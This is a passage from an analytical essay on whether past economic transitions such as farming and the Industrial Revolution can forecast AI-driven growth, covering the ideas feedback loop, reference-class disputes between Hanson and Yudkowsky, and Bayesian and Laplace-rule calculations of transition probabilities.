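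Other differences could make the new loop faster than the old one. People take about two decades to grow up, while a company can copy an AI system as soon as it has the hardware to run it. An AI system can also work faster than a person. Slow population growth in the past therefore does not limit how fast an AI workforce could grow. The need for chips, power stations and experiments might limit it, and governments could restrict how companies use AI. Davidson puts the chance that fully capable AI robots would lead to explosive growth at more than one in three, so even on his estimate these limits could well prevent it.

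### How far AI replaces labour in late 2026

AI companies already use AI to speed up AI research, so part of the feedback loop exists. *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which advances in one field help research in others. In this model, automating research makes explosive growth more likely because it offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas and strengthens these effects between fields.

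A feedback loop can exist without being strong enough to accelerate growth. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which power the tools engineers use to design better chips. This loop has run for decades without causing explosive growth across the whole economy. The paper argues that AI systems could radically speed up AI progress once they match expert researchers, but calls the existing evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. Additional researchers may duplicate each other's work, and they need computing power for experiments and data for training.

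In October 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimated the strength of the loop within AI research. The paper separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research AI produces on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Its estimated returns to research are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and a value above 1 satisfies the condition for an explosion. The 95 percent intervals, 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency, both include values below 1, so the evidence favours a self-sustaining loop but does not establish one.

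Even a self-sustaining loop in AI research would be narrower than the one in Kremer's model, where inventions raised the output that supported the next generation of inventors. Better AI could restore that full loop only if it raised output across the economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists as future work estimating the condition for self-sustaining acceleration with these wider economic feedbacks included.

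In ordinary work, people remain hard to replace. At the start of the 2026 scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, American workers still received about 60 percent of national income. If AI could already do most jobs for less money, employers would have a strong reason to use it instead of people. Companies adopt new technology slowly, so labour's share of income is a poor measure of what AI *could* do. But the loop depends on AI workers that are already producing things, and by this measure they have not yet replaced human labour across the economy.

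### Coal, wages and a long list of causes

The ideas feedback loop applies to the world as a whole, so it does not explain why the Industrial Revolution began in Britain instead of China, which had many more people. Kremer argues that ideas spread between countries, so a country's own population matters little. Belgium was richer than Zaire because it was better able to use technology invented elsewhere, not because it had more inventors. Something other than population must explain which country industrialises first.

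The economic historian Robert Allen argues in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* that Britain invented the new machines because they were profitable there. British labour was expensive and British coal was cheap, so it paid to develop machines that used more coal and fewer workers. In most other countries, the same machines would have lost money.

Allen traces these prices to trade. English woollen cloth outsold its Italian and Flemish rivals, and London, which exported it, grew from 50,000 people in 1500 to 500,000 in 1700. The city's growth made firewood scarce. By the end of the sixteenth century, wood cost twice as much as coal for the same heat, so Londoners switched to coal and mining expanded. Trade also raised wages, so more families could afford schooling and apprenticeships, which gave Britain the skilled workers it needed to build and improve machines.

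The early use of the machines fits this account. In an article for the economics website VoxEU, Allen reports that England had over 20,000 spinning jennies by the late 1780s and France had 900, although an English exile had brought one to France in 1771. The French government also sponsored a British-style ironworks in Burgundy. It had good ore, enough money and experienced English engineers, but it failed because French coal cost too much.

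Allen gives institutions and science a secondary role. He considers the end of serfdom necessary, because serfs could not move freely or keep the gains from improving their farms. But property was at least as secure in France as in England, so secure property cannot explain the difference between them. The steam engine depended on the discovery that air has weight and that condensing steam leaves a vacuum. Much of this research took place on the continent, but Allen argues that turning it into a working engine was worth the expense only in Britain, where coal mines needed pumping and had almost free fuel.

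*The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2023), however, compared English counties from the 1760s to the 1830s and found that industry grew where wages had been low and mechanical skills high. Being close to coal explained little. This does not refute Allen, because he compares Britain with other countries, and even a poorly paid English county might have had high wages by Chinese standards. But the finding makes it risky to assume that high wages were decisive.

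Many historians would add more causes. Garfinkel listed seven ways industrial economies differ from farming ones, including their energy sources, transport, schooling, legal and financial institutions, attitudes to progress and organised research. Christiano objected that a longer list makes a sudden change harder to explain. If seven causes vary independently, some will rise while others fall, and growth should change gradually. Anyone who uses the list to explain a sudden change must also explain why all seven changed together.

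Garfinkel replied that we can have evidence that the changes happened together without knowing why, and that one may have caused the next. Allen describes such a chain, in which trade led to high wages and coal mining, which then led to machines. But the chain starts around 1500, and coal made little difference to growth until the nineteenth century, so trade and new crops would have to explain much of the earlier acceleration. Christiano thought that someone forecasting a future acceleration would mostly want to know what caused that earlier part.

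AI shares some of the features in Allen's account. It could replace expensive human labour with machines and electricity. The possible savings are larger than those in cotton or iron, since wages are the largest cost in a rich economy. Companies also have a trained workforce and an established science to build on.

High wages, cheap energy and labour-saving inventions are not enough to support the analogy, because the leading economies had all three throughout the twentieth century and their growth did not speed up. Allen explains where and why people adopted certain machines, but not why growth stayed higher.

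A better parallel may be the limit that the machines removed. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of Britain's faster growth to steam power making production less dependent on land. AI could similarly make production less dependent on human labour. This would be a reason to expect faster growth only if labour is what limits growth now and AI can replace enough of it. The history of steam is not evidence for or against either condition.

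Allen's account is more useful for judging who would gain. Britain kept its lead for decades because its early machines were not profitable elsewhere. Its engineers then cut the coal needed for each unit of work from 45 pounds to 2, which made steam engines worthwhile even where fuel was expensive. Continental industry caught up between 1850 and 1873. If AI follows this pattern, high-wage countries would have the strongest reason to adopt it first, and poorer countries would follow as it became cheaper. But the pattern depended on British machines being suited to British prices, and an AI system that runs over the internet may cost about the same everywhere.

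### A size or density that must come first

According to Hanson, faster growth took so long to begin because the economy first had to pass some threshold. In another version of this explanation, a larger economy makes more attempts to find a new growth mode, so one eventually succeeds.

Hanson tentatively suggests that a change in how knowledge spread caused the industrial acceleration. Farmers passed seeds and tools to their neighbours, whereas scientists exchanged ideas with specialists in the same subject, wherever they lived. Such a network is worth joining only if each subject has enough specialists. Hanson says the early growth of scientific journals supports this idea only weakly.

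His clearest example of a threshold comes from before farming. In the model in *Growth Mode Jump Example*, people must live densely enough for contact between groups to make up for the skills they lose through imperfect copying. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, tested the model under more cautious assumptions about how skills vary and whom people choose to learn from, and its main result did not hold up. A related model, which the anthropologist Joseph Henrich developed to explain why the Tasmanians lost some of their technology, mostly held up.

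Other evidence supports a link between population and technology but not a threshold. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) studied 40 farming and herding societies and found that larger populations used more kinds of tools, and more complex ones, to get food. They note that earlier tests had given conflicting results. This steady rise fits Kremer's model at least as well as Hanson's, since it can be explained without a threshold population.

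AI would not face the obstacle in the prehistoric model, because copying a computer program does not make it worse. An AI takeoff might still have its own threshold, such as the share of research tasks that AI must be able to do before the feedback loop sustains itself. But we can't infer that threshold from the size of the economy when farming or industry became possible. Past thresholds are also easy to propose in hindsight, since the economy was always larger after a transition than before it. These thresholds give some reason to think that another growth mode is possible, but almost no reason to expect it at a particular date.

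### Which features AI shares

The table compares AI with the earlier cases in late 2026. Some of the critical differences may disappear as AI improves.

| Explanation | Feature that did the work | AI's position | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas feedback loop | Everyone can use the same idea at once | Shared | AI's discoveries are as easy to copy as anyone else's |
| Ideas feedback loop | More output leads to more workers | Shared in part | Companies can buy more AI, but only for tasks it can do |
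| Ideas feedback loop | Each new worker can do every kind of job | Critical difference for now | Production still needs people for many tasks |
| Ideas feedback loop | More workers find enough new ideas to speed up growth | Unknown | Estimates for AI research are above 1, but their intervals extend below it |
| Ideas feedback loop | Fixed inputs do not stop the loop | Unknown | Energy, chips, data or slow experiments could run short |
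| Cluster of changes | A cheap input can replace an expensive one | Shared | AI can replace some paid labour, but so could earlier machines that did not speed up growth |
| Cluster of changes | Skills, institutions and trade change together | Unknown | Historians disagree about which changes were necessary |
| Thresholds | People live densely enough to preserve and improve skills | Critical difference | AI systems can be copied exactly, so density is no obstacle to remove |
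| Thresholds | The economy reaches the required size or technology | Unknown | Nobody knows what the next threshold is, or whether there is one |

The ideas feedback loop is the best basis for the analogy. It specifies a cause, has some independent support from the isolated regions, and explains why growth could stop accelerating and later start again. It also implies that the thing to watch is whether AI can do the tasks that still need people.

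The loop doesn't determine when this will happen, which depends on progress in AI, or how large the speed-up will be, because human birth rates limited the old loop and would not limit the new one. Christiano calculates that if an automated part of the economy doubles every one to two years, it adds at least 5 percentage points to annual growth when it makes up 10 percent of output, and about 10 points a year or two later. Growth would rise quickly, but he still thinks a fast takeoff by his own test is unlikely, because the automated part would depend on the rest of the economy.

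The old loop mostly increased the number of people rather than their incomes, so it is a poor guide to who would gain from the new one. In Davidson's version, output pays for more AI workers, and whether people become richer depends on who owns those AI workers.

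## Which past cases belong in the comparison?

Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a 50-year-old smoker who runs marathons will die within ten years. Smokers, runners and 50-year-olds die at different rates, and the customer belongs to all three groups. Any case belongs to many classes with different base rates, so a forecaster has to choose among them. This is called the reference class problem. The insurer can at least look for records of smokers who run marathons, but AI forecasters have no comparable records because no economy has yet gone through an AI takeoff.

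Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, reports published estimates that AI will add between 0.1 and 30 percent to annual growth over the next decade. Shenk traces this spread to assumptions that people can already test. Changing only the past events we compare AI with can produce an even wider spread.

### Three classes, three forecasts

Hanson compares AI with two growth-mode transitions, the arrival of farming and the arrival of industry. Other forecasters compare it with a series of industrial revolutions: steam in the eighteenth century, electricity in the late nineteenth and digital technology since about 1970. Many economists instead compare it with general-purpose technologies, which most of the economy uses and which keep improving. They usually look at how these technologies affected growth in the United States.

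| Class | What happened to growth | Forecast if AI does the same |
|---|---|---|
| Growth-mode transitions | World product grew about 250 and then 145 times as fast, by Hanson's estimates | World product doubles about every two weeks |
| Industrial revolutions | Growth became 2.1 to 2.5 times as fast | Income per person doubles every 16 to 19 years |
| General-purpose technologies in the United States | Growth stayed near 2 percent a year | Income per person doubles every 35 years |

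The forecasts differ even though the classes share most of their events. The arrival of industry is both a growth-mode transition and an industrial revolution. Electricity and information technology, which the IMF (2025) links with the Second and Third Industrial Revolutions respectively, are also standard examples of general-purpose technologies.

The multipliers differ because people measure different things. Hanson gets 145 for industry by comparing the growth of world product under farming with a fitted rate of almost 12 percent a year, which the world economy has never reached. We get 2.5 if we compare English productivity growth between 1810 and 1860 with its rate over the previous two centuries. Digital technology seems to have doubled growth if we look at world income per person, but to have had no effect if we look at the United States. Poor countries can grow quickly by adopting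 technology that rich countries already have, so world growth can rise even when growth in the leading economy does not.

A forecaster who has settled on the Industrial Revolution as the precedent still has to choose a quantity to measure, a place and a set of dates. Those choices change the multiplier by a factor of nearly 60.

### A climate model that borrows its growth rate from history

Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, needed a growth forecast to estimate AI's effect on emissions. They added an AI sector to DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate. Without AI, income per person in DICE grows by 1.8 percent a year in 2100. With the AI sector added, growth settles at about 2.1 percent if AI resembles earlier information technology and reaches 4.1 percent if it resembles an industrial revolution.

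The 4.1 percent comes from multiplying 1.8 percent by about 2.3, the average of three historical multipliers. The multiplier for the First Industrial Revolution, 2.5, comes from the English productivity estimates by Bouscasse and colleagues. The other two come from historical estimates of world income per person. Its growth rose from 0.54 to 1.20 percent a year with the Second Industrial Revolution, a factor of about 2.2, and from 1.20 to 2.50 percent with the third, a factor of about 2.1.

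Ye and colleagues then chose the model's parameters to produce growth on this scale. One parameter controls how quickly new ideas become harder to find. It is 3.1 in the scenario based on information technology, following a study of American research, and 2 in the scenario based on industrial revolutions, which they describe as an assumed value. Because they adjusted the model to match the history, it provides no independent support for the 4.1 percent figure.

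The results depend heavily on the choice of scenario. With weak climate policy, AI adds 0.1°C to warming by 2100 if it resembles information technology and 0.8°C if it resembles an industrial revolution. Before subtracting climate costs, the economic gains are worth a permanent increase in consumption of about 7 percent in the first scenario and 86 percent in the second.

They turn to past revolutions because direct evidence about such a transformative AI is scarce. That is a reason to use some historical comparison, but it doesn't justify choosing this one or multiplying the baseline growth rate by the old ratio. The First Industrial Revolution raised English productivity growth from about 0.2 to 0.5 percent a year, an increase of 0.3 percentage points. If AI adds 0.3 points to a baseline of 1.8 percent, growth will be 2.1 percent, the same as in the scenario where AI resembles information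 technology. Adding the increase from each of the other two revolutions instead gives about 2.5 and 3.1 percent. We can't tell from the three cases alone whether to expect AI to repeat the old ratio or the old increase.

The ratio also depends on the starting date. If we start before 1600, when English productivity was not growing, the First Industrial Revolution has no finite multiplier.

Ye and colleagues treat 4.1 percent growth as an upper bound and at one point call it explosive, though it is far below Davidson's threshold of 30 percent. It is an upper bound only if we exclude growth-mode transitions from the comparison, and they do not argue for doing so. Their two scenarios still help show how much climate policy depends on AI's economic effects. But using 4.1 percent as a growth forecast would require a reason to expect AI to repeat the ratio, such as a shared cause.

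### Electricity, computers and 2 percent growth

American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Jones (2026) asks in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* whether AI will change this when electricity, the combustion engine, semiconductors and the internet did not. Some of these inventions also automated parts of research, for example through better scientific instruments, so AI is not the first technology to speed up the production of ideas.

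Computing is the most striking case. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. Jones explains this by weak links, essential tasks that limit output even as other tasks become cheaper. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, for example, but a person still has to decide which one. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives another example, based on Jones's essay. Spending on software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so even free software would raise total output only modestly. In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, replacing all cognitive labour, which is about half of the economy's inputs, raises output by 19 percent.

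Jones uses the historical record mainly to argue that even a very powerful technology can take a long time to affect total output. He still considers it distinctly possible that AI will accelerate growth beyond 2 percent, and in a model he built with Christopher Tonetti, growth explodes slowly as AI takes over the remaining weak links.

The steady growth rate also has more than one possible explanation. General-purpose technologies may have little effect on growth, or they may have kept it from slowing down, as Jones suggests in his slides for a February 2026 talk. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) gives some support for this second explanation, citing an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. If Jones is right, growth would have been lower without each big invention. But we can't tell from the steady rate whether AI would only replace the contribution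 of older technologies as they run out or contribute more than they did.

Steam was also a general-purpose technology, and growth sped up when it spread. The American record starts around 1870, so it covers only technologies that arrived after growth had reached its modern pace. The comparison should include steam, but forecasters can defend giving the later cases more weight. The data on them are much better, and AI is entering an economy far more like that of 1990 than that of 1760.

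Electricity may be a better guide to timing than to the eventual growth rate. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, while accepting that both were transformative. Narayanan distinguishes between inventing an AI method, developing products, early adoption, and the slower process by which people and firms adapt. He compares this with the electrification of factories, where replacing a steam engine with an electric motor brought only modest gains until owners redesigned their factories around electricity, which took decades. If AI also requires firms to reorganise, better models alone will not produce an abrupt takeoff.

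AI may differ from earlier technologies in how quickly its cost is falling. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks was falling about 13-fold a year, faster than costs had fallen for any earlier transformative technology. At that rate, AI would become 100 million times cheaper in just over seven years, whereas the comparable gain in desktop computing power took about half a century. These are different measures, but the gap is large. AI should spread much faster than earlier technologies if high prices delayed their adoption, but falling costs will help much less if the delay came from the need to reorganise work.

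The latest productivity figures don't settle which class fits AI. *Understanding AI and Productivity* (Syverson 2026) reports that American productivity has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, faster than in the 2010s. But the speed-up began when investment in AI was still small and more people than usual were changing jobs and starting businesses, so Syverson doubts that AI was the only initial cause.

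### Hanson and Yudkowsky on what counts as similar

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether the transitions to farming and industry were evidence about AI. Yudkowsky expected an AI that could improve its own design to become extremely powerful very quickly. He thought a forecast should rest on cause and effect, and that Hanson was relying on surface similarities.

One of his examples of such reasoning was artificial neural networks. Like the brain, they have many connected units, but he saw no reason to expect this resemblance to make them think. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, so the resemblance was a better clue than he allowed. But engineers couldn't learn from it how to train the networks, or how much data and computing power they would need.

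Hanson replied in *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, on Overcoming Bias, that whether a similarity is relevant depends on the purpose of the comparison, so similarities are not simply deep or superficial. For example, how hard a hammer is to carry depends on its weight and volume, while how it would look on a wall depends on its colour and texture. A mask of the same colour is relevantly similar to the hammer only for the second purpose. A comparison therefore needs an abstraction, a description that keeps some details and drops others, that suits its purpose. Hanson said that economists' studies of innovation and growth provide suitable abstractions for AI, and that by these standards the arrivals of humans, farming and industry are relevantly similar to it.

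In his reply, *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), Yudkowsky asked where the abstractions came from. To choose a category is to propose that its members will behave alike. He thought that once Hanson had used the word "singularity" for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI, most of the argument was already settled. He compared two ways to predict that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock. We could observe that other people have died from it, or work out how it would disrupt the connections between his nerves and muscles. Yudkowsky wanted a forecast of the second kind, and asked whether Hanson really meant to use a category as loose as "things that do sudden growth speedups".

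Hanson answered in the comments that Yudkowsky's own scenario was a sudden speed-up in growth caused by a stronger feedback loop. Economists had long studied this kind of growth, he argued, and thousands of researchers had spent decades testing economic abstractions on other cases, so his list of events was not arbitrary.

This is a good reason to trust economists' concepts, because nobody developed them to reach a conclusion about AI, but it supports Hanson's forecast less directly. Economists have often applied the concepts of capital, labour, ideas and the feedback among them, though mostly to data from the last two centuries. They have not tested "growth-mode transition" as a category in the same way, and the evidence that farming permanently raised the growth rate is weak. A forecaster could therefore accept Hanson's claims about economists' abstractions and still reject the two-week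 doubling time.

Yudkowsky's question also reveals a difference between Hanson's category and his hammer. We can check whether a hammer conducts electricity before anyone holds it up in a thunderstorm, but we can check whether AI causes a sudden growth speed-up only after it has happened. If causing a speed-up is the condition for membership, a forecaster has to assume AI will cause one before placing it in the category. We could then use the other members to estimate how large the speed-up would be, but not whether it will happen.

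### Reference class tennis

Two years later, in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky called the argument over categories "reference class tennis". Hanson had grouped AI with brains, humans, farming and industry. Yudkowsky said he could equally group it with the origin of life and the origin of human design, and conclude that any forecast based on past trends would be far too cautious. A third person had grouped belief in an AI takeoff with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had allegedly always been wrong. However AI turned out, one of the three could say afterwards that it had resembled their examples.

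He accepted that reference classes sometimes work very well. In one experiment, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected on average to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who simply gave an estimate expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. A student who always plans to finish homework early but finishes the day before the deadline will probably do so again. Here the past cases are numerous, resemble each other and probably have the same causes. The next case also differs from them no more than they differ from each other.

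The last condition is a useful test only if the past cases also resemble each other in whatever produced the outcome. Otherwise, a forecaster can pass it by choosing a very mixed class. For example, AI is not obviously more different from industry than industry is from the growth of animal brains. Adding brains to the list therefore makes AI fit better, but it also makes the cases less likely to share a cause.

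Hanson objected that he had never tried to end the discussion with a single extrapolation and had engaged with Yudkowsky's other arguments at length. He suggested that they compare how reliable their abstractions had been elsewhere, including Yudkowsky's "intelligence" and "self-improving". It is fair to ask this of both sides, because rejecting farming as too unlike AI doesn't provide a tested theory of self-improving machines.

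The argument is partly over words. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has proposed that people stop using the term "outside view", because they use it for base rates, trend lines, expert opinion and even the feeling that an idea is too strange. Base rates have a good record in some kinds of forecasting, and using the same term for other methods makes them seem equally reliable. Under his proposal, Hanson's forecast would be described as an analogy to a few cases combined with an extrapolation. Calling it an outside view does not give it the support that base rates give a forecast of when students will finish their homework.

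### Who gained from the earlier transitions?

Hanson also used past transitions to predict who would gain from the next one. He claimed the inequality between winners and losers had fallen with each transition. The first humans spread at the expense of other apes, which could not copy what humans did. Farmers displaced many foragers, but other foragers took up farming. After Britain industrialised, other countries bought its machines, hired its engineers and learned its methods. If the pattern continues, an AI takeoff should leave less inequality than industrialisation did.

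This argument began as a pattern over time, which Hanson then tried to explain by deeper causes. He complained that Yudkowsky still dismissed it as surface similarity. A pattern with three points can easily be a coincidence, but if we have a proposed cause, we can ask whether it applies to AI. If inequality fell because it became easier to copy those who were ahead, the forecast depends on whether poorer countries and smaller companies can copy AI systems or buy access to them cheaply. Software is easy to copy, but its owners can keep it secret and running it takes expensive chips, so the past cases don't settle how widely AI will spread.

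The unit of comparison also changes, from species to groups of people and then to countries, so it is hard to say that a single quantity has been falling. The same transition can also look much worse within one country. The IMF describes how rising demand for English weavers first raised their wages. Machines then took over weaving as well, and hand-loom weavers were soon working 18-hour days for collapsing wages. A comparison of countries would show industry spreading from Britain to its neighbours, but it would take a comparison of occupations to show what happened to the weavers.

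Both comparisons are valid, but for different questions. The spread of industry between countries is evidence about whether poor countries will catch up after an AI takeoff. The weavers' history is evidence about what will happen to workers whose jobs AI can do, provided it covers a long enough period to include both changes. Hanson's pattern could hold between countries even if an AI takeoff were very unequal within each of them.

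### A horsepower explosion

A single event can suggest different comparisons, depending on which part of it a forecaster considers most important. In Patel's interview *AGI is still 30 years away*, Tamay Besiroglu says that calling an AI takeoff an "intelligence explosion" is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Mechanical power increased enormously, but so much else changed too, including farming, transport, law, finance and cities, and Besiroglu thinks these changes may have been equally important to growth.

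Besiroglu and Ege Erdil expect AI eventually to cause explosive growth, as they argued in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. But Besiroglu argues that smarter machines alone would not be enough, so the number or intelligence of AI systems is a poor measure of how close a takeoff is. That makes the comparison most useful for judging when a takeoff might happen and how abrupt it might be. Its weakness is that an AI system might also help with many of the other changes needed, for example by designing better transport or drafting contracts, which a steam engine could not do.

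In the same interview, Erdil says that Hanson likes to extrapolate the share of the economy that AI has automated. That share is still very small, so the method implies that full automation will take centuries. Hanson's growth modes, however, mostly put the next transition within this century. The two forecasts do not strictly conflict, because something other than AI could cause the transition. But both extrapolate from history, and the choice of what to extrapolate could greatly change how soon someone decides to prepare for AI.

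### Is the disagreement really about history?

Fisher and Severini think disputes about AI's future often reflect different philosophies of history. They call people who expect AI to change society profoundly transformationalists, and their opponents sceptics. Strong transformationalists treat the change as inevitable, while weaker ones call it likely. Some sceptics make long-range forecasts themselves, and others doubt that anyone can.

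The two sides differ over how much history to include. Transformationalists often go back to the first humans, or even to the Big Bang, and see a long acceleration. Most economists look at decades, or a few centuries at most, and see growth that comes and goes. Fisher and Severini describe three possible futures by comparing how fast innovations and bottlenecks, the obstacles that new ideas have to overcome, grow. Technology stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster, advances steadily if the two keep pace, and accelerates if innovations grow faster.

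The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts accelerating progress, while the critic Theodore Modis expects progress to level off in an S-shaped curve. The early part of an S-curve looks much like an exponential, so both can fit the same data. Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies level off, but he thinks that new ones take over and keep the overall trend going. Modis once used an S-curve to predict that internet use would level off at about 72 percent, but in the United States it has since passed 90 percent. An S-curve makes sense for internet use, which cannot exceed 100 percent of the population, but technology as a whole has no such obvious ceiling.

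Fisher and Severini are right that data alone cannot tell us how far back to look, but they go too far when they suggest that scientific evidence cannot settle the disagreement. One of their main questions is whether a machine can be genuinely intelligent. For a growth forecast, we only need to know whether a machine can do the work, and we can observe that. We can also observe whether firms still need people for particular tasks, and whether research speeds up when AI does more of it. People with different views of history could agree in advance on what such observations would imply.

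### Reasons that do not assume the answer

Some common reasons for choosing a comparison class already include a forecast about AI. Grouping AI with farming and industry because it will transform the economy assumes a large effect. Grouping it with electricity because it is "only a technology" assumes that it will not replace labour much more fully than electricity did. Being a technology also doesn't distinguish electricity from the farming and industrial cases, since ploughs and steam engines were technologies too.

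It is better to choose a class by a feature we could have recognised before knowing the outcome, and then include every case that has it. General-purpose technologies come close to meeting this standard if we include steam. Growth-mode transitions do not, because they are defined by their outcome, faster growth. A fairer version of that class would also include periods that looked promising but led to no lasting speed-up, such as Song China's period of rapid population growth. Including them would help us estimate how often such conditions lead to a lasting speed-up, as well as how large the successful speed-ups were.

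A cause is better still if it explains why some past cases sped up growth and others did not. The ideas feedback loop, as Open Philanthropy describes it, does this. By the time electricity and computers spread, extra output no longer led to more people, and neither technology restored the loop by replacing every kind of labour. This explanation requires no assumption about AI, but it depends on the disputed claim that the loop drove the earlier acceleration.

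As long as AI can do only some jobs, its economic effects should look more like those of electricity or computing. If it takes over the tasks that still need people, farming-era growth will become the better comparison. AI could therefore move from one class to the other as it improves, and a forecaster who puts it permanently in either will miss this possibility.

The best class also depends on the conclusion being drawn. The earlier accelerations show that growth can rise enormously, even though most inventions since 1870 left American growth unchanged. Electrification is more useful for estimating how long firms will take to adopt AI, because we know something about why they were slow to adopt electricity. None of the three classes gives a good estimate of how much faster growth would become, since the answer changes so much with the quantity, place and dates the forecaster chooses.

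## How far should two or three past cases move a forecast?

Suppose a forecaster accepts that farming and industry are the right comparison for AI. Bayes's theorem gives the form of any change to the forecast:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves a forecast unchanged. A forecaster who gives a faster growth mode a 10 percent chance has odds of 1 to 9, and evidence with a ratio of 3 raises the odds to 3 to 9, or a 25 percent chance.

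The likelihood ratio for past transitions may be 1, since farming and industry arrived whether or not an AI takeoff is coming. They are evidence about a takeoff only if all three share something, such as a cause or an underlying rate, that affects how likely each one is.

### What links one case to another

Bartha (2022), in *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation*, gives an example with two boxes. Someone tosses a coin. If it lands heads, they put a coin biased towards heads in each box, and if it lands tails, they put a coin biased towards tails in each. They then take one box out of the room. Tossing the coin from the other box gives us evidence about the coin we can't see.

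Suppose the original coin is fair and each biased coin lands on its favoured side 80 percent of the time. If we toss the coin we have and get heads, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so the probability that the missing coin favours heads rises from 50 to 80 percent. If a separate toss had decided the coin in each box, the ratio would be 1 and we would learn nothing about the missing coin.

Now suppose we think there is only a 10 percent chance that a single toss decided both boxes. One result of heads then raises the probability from 50 to 53 percent. Even if we tossed our coin a million times and became certain of its bias, the probability would only reach 55 percent. In *Hawking radiation and analogue experiments*, Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues modelled how far laboratory stand-ins for black holes can confirm a theory about real ones, and found a similar limit: the support levels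 off as researchers add more kinds of stand-in. Similarly, better data on ancient farming will hardly change the forecast of someone who doubts that farming and AI share a cause.

Forecasters also already know about these transitions, so the cases can help set a starting probability but can't justify a new update each time someone mentions them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's argument that people who follow a rule for raising their confidence without new evidence will accept sets of bets that guarantee a loss.

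### An illustration with doublings

To get a numerical forecast from past cases, we have to treat them as interchangeable in some respect. Cases are exchangeable if the probability we give to a series of outcomes depends only on how many successes it contains, not on their order. For three doublings of world product to be exchangeable, "transition, nothing, nothing" would have to be as probable as "nothing, nothing, transition".

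Zabell's *The Rule of Succession* (1989) traces this idea to the philosopher W. E. Johnson. We can treat events like draws from an urn only to the extent that we judge them exchangeable, and that judgment can't be derived from the mathematics. Even if events are exchangeable, past successes don't necessarily make another more likely. For example, if only three speed-ups were possible, each one would leave fewer to come.

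We also need to say what we believed before seeing any cases. The mathematician Laplace assumed that every possible chance of success, from 0 to 1, was equally likely. After s successes in n trials, his rule of succession gives the next trial this probability of success:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. By Hanson's count, the three growth modes had produced about 26 doublings of world product by 2000. If each doubling is a trial and the arrivals of farming and industry are the two successes, the chance of a transition in the next doubling is 3/28, or about 11 percent. The chance of at least one in the next two is:

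1 − (25/28 × 26/29) ≈ 20 percent

Two doublings take about 40 years at the recent pace. Counting the doubling since 2000, which brought no transition, lowers the chance of a transition during the next doubling only slightly, to 10 percent.

Laplace's starting assumption is hard to defend here because it gives the first doubling a 50 percent chance of bringing a transition. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, raised this problem for forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and no more expensively. If each year counts as a trial, Laplace's rule implies that the field's founders in 1956 should have been 91 percent confident that AGI would arrive within ten years.

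To fix this, Davidson chooses the first-trial probability separately, using common sense and comparable cases. Laplace's rule in effect adds two imaginary trials to the record, one of them a success. A first-trial probability of 1 in 100 adds 100 imaginary trials with one success. The table applies this to the growth example.

| Assumption | Next doubling | Next two doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, two transitions | 11% | 20% |
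| Half an imaginary success in one imaginary trial | 9% | 17% |
| First-trial probability of 1 in 10 | 8% | 16% |
| First-trial probability of 1 in 100 | 2% | 5% |
| Laplace's rule, counting only industry | 7% | 14% |

The same history moves forecasts in opposite directions depending on where they start. Someone who starts with Laplace's assumption lowers their probability for the next doubling from 50 to 11 percent, while someone who starts at 1 percent raises it to 2 percent.

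### The choice of clock is a causal assumption

The trials could just as easily be centuries instead of doublings. Two transitions in two million years are then two successes in 20,000 trials, and Laplace's rule gives a probability of 3/20,002, or about 0.015 percent, per century. That is about 0.006 percent over the next 40 years, compared with 20 percent when we count doublings. The two answers differ by a factor of more than 3,000, although they use the same two events and the same rule.

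A forecaster who counts centuries assumes that a transition was as likely in any century of the Stone Age as it is in this one. If the forecaster counts doublings of the economy instead, the assumption is that the chance depends on economic growth, perhaps because each doubling brings the economy closer to some threshold or allows more attempts at something new. These are claims about what causes transitions, and the choice between them affects the forecast far more than the choice of prior.

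The size of the unit can also affect the answer, but this problem is easier to fix. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, consider a region that has had no earthquakes for a decade. If the decade is one trial, Laplace's rule gives a 67 percent chance of another quiet decade. If it is ten yearly trials, the chance is 52 percent. The answers differ because each unit implies a different belief about earthquakes before the decade began. After S events in a period of length T, they recommend this formula for the chance of no event in a further period t:

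(1 + t/T)^−(S + 1)

This gives the same result in years as in months. It doesn't help us choose between years and doublings, because a doubling once took many thousands of years and now takes about 19.

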